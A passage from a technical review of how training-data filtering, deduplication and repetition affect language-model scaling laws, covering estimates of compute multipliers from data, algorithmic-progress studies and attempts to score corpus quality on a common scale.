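These values are rough, because rounding in the published exponents alone could move the 35 to anywhere between about 20 and 60. The direction is still clear enough. The multiplier reaches 100 only near 10^27 FLOP, about 500,000 times the compute of the largest run. It grows only because the fits give the two corpora different floors. If the floors were equal, it would shrink, because deduplication lowered both exponents.

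The floor is also the constant that such runs measure least accurately. A floor of 0.05 would mean that a perfect model gives the correct next token a probability of about 95% on average. With the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, that probability is 18%, which is more plausible for human writing. The plotted curves extend to 10^35 FLOP. By the published constants, the loss for the deduplicated corpus drops below 0.50, the other corpus's floor, at around 4 × 10^30 FLOP. Beyond that point the gain is infinite, because no amount of compute spent on the other corpus would reach the same loss.

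The team noticed the problem with the floors. In an appendix, it fitted the law to 299 pairs of training corpus and test text, and the floor came out below 0.1 in 59% of them. This happened most often when the test text was specialized, such as code or academic papers, and when there were few large runs to fit. The team then pulled each floor toward an estimate based on word frequencies, which cut that share to 3.3%. The corpora still differed in their exponents and coefficients, which supports the general finding that data changes the shape of the curve. However, the team did not recalculate the hundredfold gain in the appendix.

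The deduplication test in DataComp-LM suggests a much smaller effect. Deduplication raised the core score by 2.1 points at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Based on how fast RefinedWeb's score rises with compute near that scale, training with about 1.5 times as much compute would give the same gain. The two experiments used different deduplication methods, starting corpora and tests, so their results needn't match exactly. But the factor of 100 is not a safe basis for correcting a capability prediction, because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the models that were trained, whereas the factor of 1.5 comes from trained models.

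### Why a strict filter gets costlier

All the QualityPajama runs used fresh text, but a developer with much more compute may not have enough of it. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) examined this case for models that learn to match images with captions. They started from a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps the best-matching 10%. After training on 128 million examples (counting repeats), the model trained on the filtered pool was 7.5 points ahead in average accuracy over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool was ahead. By then, the model trained on the filtered pool had seen each pair more than 30 times.

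To predict where such reversals happen, they ranked the pool by quality and fitted a separate curve to each of its four best tenths. The error after n examples is

y = a · n^b + d

The exponent b is negative, and a larger absolute value means more useful data. It was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth tenth. The team then assumed that b shrinks toward zero with repetition, reaching b · (1/2)^(k/τ) after k repeats, where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. After about four passes, another pass over the best tenth taught the model less than a first pass over the fourth tenth.

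The best filter therefore keeps more of the pool as training gets longer. In the fitted curves for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, keeping 10% of the pool was best up to 100 million examples, keeping 20% was best up to 350 million, and keeping 30% was best beyond that. These numbers don't apply to text, because image-caption models compare every example in a batch with the others, and their developers routinely make 30 or 40 passes over the data, while language model developers have rarely made more than three or four. The team also cautions that the reversal could come later with a larger pool.

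Repeated text seems to lose its value faster as a language model grows. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and estimated how much fresh text the repeats could replace. By their fit, a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter gains at most the equivalent of four more corpora of fresh text, however many times the corpus is repeated. At 100 billion parameters the fit puts this limit at half a corpus, but that is far beyond the size of the models they trained.

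How soon a developer runs out of data depends on the filter and on the number of tokens per parameter. The table gives the compute at which one pass uses up each corpus. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is close to Chinchilla's, and Mohri and colleagues take the ratio of 600 from DeepSeek V4, a recent open model.

| Corpus | Tokens | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 600 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
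| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 24 trillion | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Unfiltered pool | 240 trillion | 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |

Frontier developers have passed the first row already, unless they add other sources. Nearly all the controlled comparisons of corpora sit well below it.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues created this shortage on purpose. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool and made five filtered versions of it.

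| Filter | Share of the sample kept |
|---|---|
| At least two uses of common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition within the document | 45.3% |
| Classifier for English | 28.2% |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM-Baseline procedure | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for more and more passes, tuning a setting that limits overfitting, until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. They compared the best loss each version could give, however much compute it took. They measured loss on C4 (cleaned web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational pages) and Cosmopedia (synthetic textbooks).

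With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample did worse than the four looser filters and showed no sign of catching up. With 330 million parameters or more, it did better than all five filters after enough training. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample. As compute increased, the unfiltered text went from worst to best. Three easy benchmarks showed about the same trend, with more noise.

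In the first comparison, DCLM-Baseline had only about 14 million tokens left, far too few for a billion-parameter model. The team repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and it still did worse than the unfiltered sample. Extreme scarcity is therefore a less likely explanation, though the unfiltered sample was still almost seven times larger. Loss on ordinary web pages favors a corpus of ordinary web pages, but two of the three test texts are educational, and the result was the same on each.

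The team also deliberately added two kinds of junk to the training data. Random strings of letters hurt small models but made less difference as the models grew. The other kind was extra web documents with their words in random order. At 330 million parameters, models trained with up to several times as much scrambled text as real text eventually beat the model trained without it. A scrambled page about France still contains the word "Paris", so a model can learn something from the page if it has enough capacity to treat scrambled text separately from ordinary prose. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements in otherwise normal prose to do real harm. In a small check of four academic subjects, they found at least ten times as many web pages that supported the correct answers as pages that contradicted them.

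### The projection to 10^30 FLOP

A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny next to the web, so the team tested whether the reversal also occurs with larger pools. Here they compared the unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. For each model size and pool size, they found the best loss that the RefinedWeb version could reach with any number of passes. They defined the crossing point as the smallest number of training tokens at which the same model, trained on the unfiltered pool, beats that loss. This test is strict because, at equal compute, the unfiltered model may overtake the filtered one somewhat earlier.

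For billion-parameter models, the crossing points were roughly these:

| Unfiltered pool | Passes over it | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 FLOP |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 FLOP |

Larger models needed fewer passes over the data before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. With 80 million parameters, unfiltered text did better on the smallest pool but never on the largest. For it to do better on a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the model therefore needs to be far larger and trained for far longer.

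To estimate how much compute that takes, the team tried two rules linking model size to training length: 600 training tokens per parameter, and four passes over the pool. Under each rule, they found the pool size at which the crossing point for a given model size satisfies the rule, which gives one pair of pool size and compute per model size. The pairs for each rule lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Extended to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, both lines give about 10^30 FLOP.

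The agreement between the rules is weak evidence because they describe very different runs. At 10^30 FLOP, four passes through the pool would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while 600 tokens per parameter would mean about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes. The good fit of the lines is also weak evidence, because there is only one point per model size. No run by the team took more than about three days on eight H200 chips, or at most 2 × 10^21 FLOP even at full speed, so the projection covers almost nine orders of magnitude. The required compute grows roughly as the square of the pool size, and a 10% error in that exponent would change the answer about tenfold.

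Mohri and colleagues list further limits. They trained only dense models, with no mid-training, source reweighting or fine-tuning. A small random sample of the web contains few duplicates, but the full pool contains many, so a smaller share of its text is distinct. Their pool also predates most machine-written pages. They expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is the bottleneck. By their estimate, this covers every model trained so far, since 10^30 FLOP is 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs. They cite a forecast of 10^29 FLOP for 2030.

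The 10^30 figure applies to removing the filter altogether. A developer may have reason to loosen a strict filter at much less compute, once the text that passes it starts to run out. Mohri and colleagues did not measure the compute at which a looser filter overtakes DCLM-Baseline on a large pool, although that threshold matters more to today's developers.

### How often a small run picks the better corpus

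Small experiments are useful for choosing data because curves don't cross all the time. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 corpora and found that small runs correctly predicted which of two corpora would do better in large runs about 80% of the time. That means about 60 of the 300 pairs came out in the wrong order. The small runs used 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the large ones used 44 times as much.

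The share of correct choices depends on the benchmark. ARC-Easy gave useful rankings with very little compute, HellaSwag needed much more, and BoolQ was close to useless until the small runs were nearly as large as the target. When the team ranked the corpora by the probability that small models gave to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, it could predict over 80% of the choices on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the target compute. This worked for two sets of coding tasks that the small models could hardly solve, but not for mathematics.

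A ranking made at one scale misses any crossing that happens at a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues conclude from the 80% figure that crossings which change the outcome are fairly rare, though they also saw the curves cross frequently and could not easily tell real crossings from noise. The figure weights a wrong choice between two nearly equal corpora the same as one between a good corpus and a bad one, so relying on the small runs may do little harm on average. All the models trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the results don't show whether much longer training would change the order.

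### Why some rankings hold and others reverse

DataComp-LM's rankings were stable, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between scales. This is compatible with a fifth of DataDecide's pairs being ranked in the wrong order, because swapping two close neighbors in a ranking barely lowers the correlation but counts as a full error in DataDecide.

DataComp-LM's results conflict with those of Mohri and colleagues mostly because the two studies differ in how much fresh text was available. DataComp-LM's largest comparison run trained on 276 billion tokens, far fewer than the 3.8 trillion in the finished DCLM-Baseline, so its rankings measure how much a model learns from fresh text of each kind. Mohri and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from a fixed portion of the web with no limit on training. The same strictly filtered documents can win the first comparison and lose the second, because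 strict filtering leaves less text to train on and each repetition teaches the model less.

The choice of measure adds to the difference. DataComp-LM used benchmarks, and its classifier selects text that resembles answers to questions. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, which measures how well a model predicts all sorts of text, including much that no benchmark tests. They cite earlier work in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. Benchmark results are more relevant to an outsider who cares about what a model can do, but the benchmarks in the small-pool experiments were too easy and too noisy to support firm conclusions.

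Repetition cannot explain the crossings in QualityPajama, because those models never repeated a document. Many of the corpora are successive filterings of the same pages, so they perform similarly and a small change in a fitted constant can reorder them. Many of the crossings are also extrapolated beyond the largest run. Real reversals do happen with unrepeated text. For example, DCLM-Baseline overtook FineWeb-Edu in DataComp-LM's larger runs. In the examples with measured scores on both sides of the crossing, either the corpora started with similar scores or one of them was unusual, like MixtureVitae.

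A corpus with a large lead at 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP is therefore likely to still be ahead at 10^24, provided the developer has enough of it. The size of the lead is much less certain, since a modest difference in exponent or floor can multiply or erase it over that range. Supply is already a practical problem. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, more than six times the length of DCLM-Baseline. A multiplier measured on a single pass over DCLM-Baseline would not apply to such a run, because the developer would have to repeat the corpus or fill most of the run with other data.

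## Evidence from released models and the history of progress

Controlled experiments on data use far less compute than frontier training, but outsiders have tested many released models that were trained with much more. Researchers can estimate each model's training compute from its parameter and token counts, then compare scores and release dates across models to measure how much less compute a given score needs each year. Most papers call this reduction algorithmic progress, but it includes the effects of everything developers changed in the meantime, such as their training text.

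### How the method works

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, spanning eight orders of magnitude of compute, with their losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, a set of older newspaper text. They assumed that parameters and tokens both become more useful at a steady rate as the years pass. Apart from the floor, which their data could not pin down and which they generally left out, their law is

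L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which the two shortfalls shrink. The second term equals B/(qD)^β with q = e^(b·t/β), so a token in year t has the same effect as q tokens in the reference year. The multiplier q doubles every (β/b) · ln 2 years. The same applies to parameters, and because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rates of the two multipliers add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

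By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), so it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this rate is equivalent to having about 22,000 times more compute, while actual training compute grew about a million times. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000 figure because no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times.

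The law has no term for what the corpus contains. If every developer had switched from C4 to DCLM-Baseline and changed nothing else, q would have risen just as it would if they had all adopted a better optimizer. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations and say that their figure covers both algorithms and data quality. Splitting the gain into a part for parameters and a part for tokens doesn't separate the two, because better text may shrink both shortfalls and a better algorithm can learn more from each token. Most of the gain in their fits came through the token term, but Anson Ho, the first author, now considers this weak evidence that better data was responsible, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

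### Later estimates and their errors

In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho collected the estimates made since then. They include one by Aaron Scher, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives models a common capability score even when they were tested on different benchmarks. These later estimates are based mostly on pretraining but include some gains from further training.

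| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Scher | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| The same, by matching individual models | 10 times | 2 to 400 (range) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

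Ho means his guess to cover all training, including post-training. At a rate of 10 times a year, comparing a new model with one released two years earlier requires multiplying the new model's compute by 100. At the ends of his interval, the factor would be 4 or 2,500.

Matching individual models is simple but very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this implies progress of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year. Ho treats such cases as dubious outliers and looks mainly at the median trend across comparisons. Another of his examples implies a more modest 2 to 5 times a year, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scoring much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute.

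*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a different weakness, which affects statistical models. The law of Ho and colleagues gives all developers in the same year the same q, although some clearly have better algorithms and data than others. Developers also choose how many tokens to train on after seeing how good their methods are. If the better developers use more tokens, the fit attributes some of the effect of their better methods to the extra tokens, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. If they use fewer, it underestimates β and overestimates the rate of progress. Strict filtering could cause this second error, since it leaves fewer but more useful tokens.

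Whitfill simulated the error using the real models' dates and token counts. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between a developer's token count and its unobserved quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much he assumed developers differ. He also noticed that Ho and colleagues' β is about 0.04, while a re-analysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments gives 0.37. Since the estimated rate is b/β, this suggests that progress is overstated about ninefold. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce a 2.7-fold annual gain to about 12% a year.

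That correction is probably too large, and Whitfill calls it a first pass. A law without a floor needs smaller exponents in any case. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens has a loss of 2.39, and doubling the tokens lowers the loss by 2.5%. In a law with only the data term and no floor, an exponent of about 0.04 gives the same drop. Leaving out the floor also shrinks b, so b/β can still be about right, and Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor did not change their halving time. Selection is still a problem, but nobody knows whether it makes the estimate too high or too low.

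### The argument that most progress is data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, although the two models' algorithms do not look very different. One explanation is that most of the gain comes from better text, and Ho credits the best argument for it to Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on barely curated web pages, and now they use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on training data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable.

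This evidence is more convincing about what changed than about how much it mattered, and none of it measures a compute multiplier. Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves them. Qwen3 also trained on a larger corpus than Llama 2, so its lead is partly due to compute.

### The argument that most progress comes from scale

The main competing account, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), attributes most of the gain to two changes. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, to transformers, which nearly all current language models use. The other is Hoffmann and colleagues' correction of earlier advice that had led developers to build models too large for the number of tokens they trained on.

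The team trained models of both architectures on C4. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and were trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The loss above the floor fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.089) for a transformer built in the 2017 style. By the formula for unequal exponents in the first section, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows as C^0.33, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. Newer components, such as different activation functions and position encodings, hardly changed the exponent.

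Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical leading model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better split between parameters and tokens for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the first two factors make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, a yearly rate of progress partly measures how fast developers increase training compute. The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that pace, the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens by about 60% a year even without new inventions, but the same series of models shows no progress if the baseline is an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM.

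*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the point as settled. Economists usually assume that capability equals software quality times training compute. The paper offers an extreme alternative, in which capability equals compute times the smaller of software quality and compute, so better software stops helping once compute stops growing. But the evidence for this is weaker than the paper implies, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 65,000 times the compute of their largest run.

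### How Gundlach and colleagues treat data

The 88% excludes gains from data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the training corpus. They relied on the literature, mainly DataComp-LM, to estimate that better data contributed a factor of at most 3, and judged this too uncertain to include in the total of 3,360. They chose 3 because most older web corpora in DataComp-LM were within that factor of one another. DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over C4 in DataComp-LM's experiments was about 4 to 6.

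Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and they name data selection as one possible reason. If data explained the whole shortfall, it would account for 19% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. But the size of the shortfall is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, so data could explain anything from a factor of 45 to nothing. The paper's total has also changed a lot between versions. The version Ho reviewed had a gain of over 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP, which seemed to explain nearly all the progress without data.

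The two sides also partly measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain progress in predicting Wikipedia and newspaper text, whereas developers increasingly choose their data to improve benchmark scores and performance on useful tasks. Much of that effort would hardly lower the loss on an encyclopedia article. The two sides also cover different periods. The switch to transformers dominates any history that starts in 2012, but it doesn't affect a comparison between GPT-2 and its successors, which are all transformers. In the September 2026 grid of corpora and recipes, which covered only transformers and scored them on benchmarks, new corpora brought a larger gain than new recipes. Data could therefore account for little of the progress in loss since 2012 but much of the progress in benchmark scores since 2019.

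Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter. Better data can explain why models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot. But he doesn't think data explains everything, because some estimates in his table show very fast progress even after attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic text. He adds that better data could itself make the scaling curve steeper, in which case the two explanations overlap.

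### Two attempts to divide the credit

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives a more detailed breakdown. Its author accepts most of Gundlach and colleagues' account and estimates that, beyond the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have probably brought a gain of less than 10 times since 2018. As a check, the author considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's core score on the DataComp-LM benchmarks. Training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. The author splits this reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for using the hardware better, 5 for learning algorithms and 8 for data.

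Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so by this account data explains a little over half of the saving in training compute on a logarithmic scale. The 8 is a guess that the author chose to make the four factors multiply to 600. It is plausible, because GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit and nanochat on FineWeb-Edu, and the grid showed a gain of 12 for a similar change of corpora. This agreement supports the guess somewhat, but it isn't independent evidence from released models.

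Critics reply that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of changes, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 combine dozens. Gundlach's team answers that most of those changes came after 2023, outside the period the team set out to explain.

The critics' best example of a large gain from methods may be partly or wholly a gain from data. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reaches the same HellaSwag score as two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Nothing in its published architecture obviously explains this, but its corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books as The Pile, which both later families used. The tenfold gap could come from the books, from unpublished know-how or from both, and the public record isn't enough to tell which.

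### How much model families differ

For someone predicting capability from a declaration, the total error matters more at first than its causes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured how well compute predicts scores across developers. They collected 77 pretrained models in 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes made in much the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Some families were trained on unusual corpora, such as synthetic text for Phi and program code for StarCoder.

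The team combined each model's scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, into a few underlying measures of capability. A single measure explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three explained about 97%. Within a family f, each measure rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

S is the capability measure, θ_f is the family's slope and ν_f is its starting level. The fit within families was good, with an R² above 0.9, but with 77 models in 21 families, most lines run through only three or four points. No single line fits all the families, because both θ_f and ν_f differ between them.

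Ruan and colleagues put the differences between families in units of compute. They asked how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model on a given task. If w and b are the slope and starting level of the Llama 2 line for that task, and P is the other model's capability on the same scale, the answer is

log C_equivalent = (P − b)/w

This is effective compute with Llama 2 as the reference. A family's multiplier stays the same at every scale only if its line has the same slope as Llama 2's.

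To test the method, the team fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which small models do little better than chance. Predictions from the capability measures were accurate, while predictions from training compute had much larger errors. The team published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves still predicted well, which makes it unlikely that the team had merely tuned the method to the models it already had.

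Two models with the same declared compute can therefore differ substantially in capability. The scatter between families shows how wrong a compute-only prediction can be, but not how much of that error a description of the training data would remove. Phi and StarCoder differ from Llama 2 in architecture, tokenizer and length of training as well as in their text, and no two families in the collection differ only in their corpus. Adding more models would reduce the noise without separating these causes, because each developer chooses all of them together.

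The capability measures don't help much before a model is available either, because they are calculated from the model's own benchmark scores. Anyone who can run those benchmarks has less need of a declaration of compute. An outsider who has tested a developer's earlier models in the same family could instead fit a line to their scores against training compute and extend it to the compute declared for the next model. This avoids comparing developers, but it assumes that the next model's data will resemble the last one's, which would be wrong if the developer had greatly improved its corpus.

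### How much of the lead is familiarity with the test

Some of the scatter may come from how closely the training text resembles the benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of an evaluation when preparing a model, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text. They distinguish this from training on the actual test questions and do not regard it as cheating. To adjust for it, they gave every model further training on similar task data before comparing the models.

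Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones with the same pretraining compute before the adjustment, but that both followed the same scaling curve after it. Accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, so the sudden improvement that large models seem to show on MMLU was partly because small models had too little training on the task. An earlier version of *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* argues that the same effect may explain why one developer's models look better than another's.

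This supports Millidge's view in one respect, since a newer model's head start on the test came from its training data. It also weakens the case for treating that head start as a general multiplier, because the older models caught up after brief training on task data. An outsider who estimated effective compute from raw MMLU scores would credit the newer models with an advantage that might not carry over to other work. But the experiment can't rule out broader improvements, which might show up on other tasks or be too small to detect among models that vary in so many ways.

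### Losses on two texts

The most direct evidence on data among these studies comes from comparing a model's loss on one text with its loss on another. Suppose that both losses fall with compute along ordinary scaling curves:

x = E_x + K_x · C^(−γ_x) and y = E_y + K_y · C^(−γ_y)

Solving the first for C and putting the result into the second gives

y − E_y = K_y · [(x − E_x)/K_x]^(γ_y/γ_x)

When one loss is plotted against another on logarithmic axes, with the minimum achievable loss subtracted from each, models of every size trained on the same corpus lie on one straight line, so the relation does not include compute. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* reports relations of this form between training corpora and between a corpus and downstream tasks, and they held at up to 20 times the largest compute used to fit them.

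Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the pretraining corpus determines which line a model falls on. Model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture, such as that between Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a state-space model), had little influence. In the February 2025 preprint, they also named the tokenizer as a decisive factor, but the published version lists it among those with limited influence.

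The algebra suggests why algorithms and data affect the loss-to-loss line differently. An architecture that acts as a multiplier m on compute replaces C with mC in both curves. Because C drops out when one loss is expressed in terms of the other, the line stays the same and the model only moves further along it. A corpus with more code changes the loss on code relative to the loss on prose, which shifts the line. Loss-to-loss comparisons can therefore help separate the effects of algorithms and data, which are combined in a graph of scores against compute.

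An outsider can't get the multiplier they need from these lines. If a better corpus helped equally with both texts, as though every token counted for two, the model would only move along the same line, just as it would with extra compute. Two models on different lines were probably trained on different kinds of text, but either could be the one that used its compute more efficiently.

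## Whether data quality can be put on a common scale

Training compute is a single number that anyone can calculate from a model's size and the length of its training. If data quality could also be measured as a single number, a developer could report both, and an outsider could combine them into effective compute. For this to work, two people measuring the same corpus would have to get roughly the same quality number, and that number would have to correspond to a compute multiplier.

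### Quality as a term in the scaling law

The best case for such a number comes from Subramanyam and colleagues, whose idea of an effective sample size appeared in the first section. They add a quality parameter Q to the scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ)

Q is 1 for clean data and falls toward 0 as the data get worse, and γ sets how much a loss of quality matters. Since D^β · Q^γ equals (D · Q^(γ/β))^β, training on D tokens of quality Q gives the same loss as training on D · Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. At a fixed model size, the compute multiplier relative to clean data is therefore

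Q^(γ/β)

The team set Q by damaging clean text. It drew samples of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens from C4. In up to 50% of each sample's documents, it replaced half the tokens with random ones. A sample with 30% of its documents damaged has Q = 0.7. The team then trained language models with about 100 million parameters three times on each version, and the largest runs took about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. It also trained translation models on English and German sentence pairs, blanking out tokens instead of randomizing them.

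For the language models, γ and β were both about 0.40, so the multiplier is roughly Q. A corpus with half its documents damaged is worth about as much as a clean corpus half its size, as if the damaged documents taught the model nothing. For translation, γ was 0.17 and β was 0.25, so the multiplier for the same share of damage is 0.62. The exponent to compare with the theory of Subramanyam and colleagues is γ/β, which for the language models is close to 1, the value the theory gives for simple random noise. They instead conclude from the low values of γ that models tolerate moderate damage better than the theory predicts.

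The formula fits less well at the largest scale. The multipliers in the table come from a curve drawn through the three losses for clean training text.

| Training tokens | Loss, clean text | Loss, half the documents damaged | Gap in the fitted law | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.05 | about 0.35 |

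At 10 billion tokens, the damage raised the loss by 0.09, almost twice the increase the fitted law predicts. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the discrepancy. Damaged text may also raise the floor of the loss, which would make the multiplier keep falling with scale. So even when a single parameter controls data quality, its value doesn't convert into a fixed multiplier.

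Real corpora are harder to score because nobody has added a known amount of damage to them, and most differences between them aren't damage. A page of celebrity gossip can be clean and still teach a model less chemistry than a textbook does. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest assigning Q = 1 to a small trusted collection, measuring several faults in the corpus, and combining them in a weighted sum, the deficiency Δ. Quality is then Q = exp(−Δ). The weights come from judgment or preliminary experiments.

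Two developers who chose different weights would get different values of Q for the same corpus. For a corpus with a fault that measures 0.5, for example, a weight of 0.4 gives Q = 0.82 and a weight of 1 gives Q = 0.61. Q also can't exceed 1, so a developer whose text is better than the trusted collection can't report the improvement without changing the scale for everyone.

### Scoring a corpus by its statistics

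Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, calculate quality from the text alone. They replace the number of tokens in the scaling law with a number of effective tokens:

D_q = D · exp(c1 · diversity + c2 · syntheticity)

Diversity is the size of the text after compression with gzip, a common file compressor, divided by its original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so it has low diversity. Syntheticity measures how easily Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, can predict the text. Both take little enough compute to be practical on large samples, and anyone with the corpus could check them.

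The team trained over 200 models on random web text, selected web text and paraphrases, with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters and up to about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. It fitted the law to average accuracy on eight benchmarks, and the predicted and actual accuracies had a correlation of 0.83. This supports the law less than it seems to, because the team calculated the correlation on the same runs it had used for the fit. Larger models also score higher whatever their data, so a formula with a useless quality term could still predict accuracy fairly well.

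The fitted constants give more reason for doubt. c1 was −12.8, so text counts for more if it compresses better. By this formula, repeating a corpus's paragraphs could raise its quality.

The diversity measurement is also unstable. It was 0.364 for the whole pool of web text and 0.463 for a random 90% of the pool. By the formula, a token from the whole pool is therefore worth 3.6 tokens from the 90% sample, although the two contain mostly the same documents. The formula gives the mixture of selected and synthetic text an advantage of about 3.4 over a random tenth of the pool, which is no larger than this artifact. Better measures of diversity may be possible. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) identifies the lack of an effective measure as an obstacle and proposes a score based on using a language model to sort text into clusters.

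### What a classifier's score measures

In practice, developers mostly score documents with trained classifiers. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues, 2026) studied what these scores capture. The researchers, most of them at Apple, used a small language model to represent each document's content as 384 numbers. They then trained a classifier to distinguish a web crawl from a reference text treated as high quality, much as Li and colleagues did for DCLM-Baseline. The classifier's score estimates how likely a document is to come from the reference text.

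A perfect classifier of this kind would give a document the score

s = p_ref/(p_ref + p_web)

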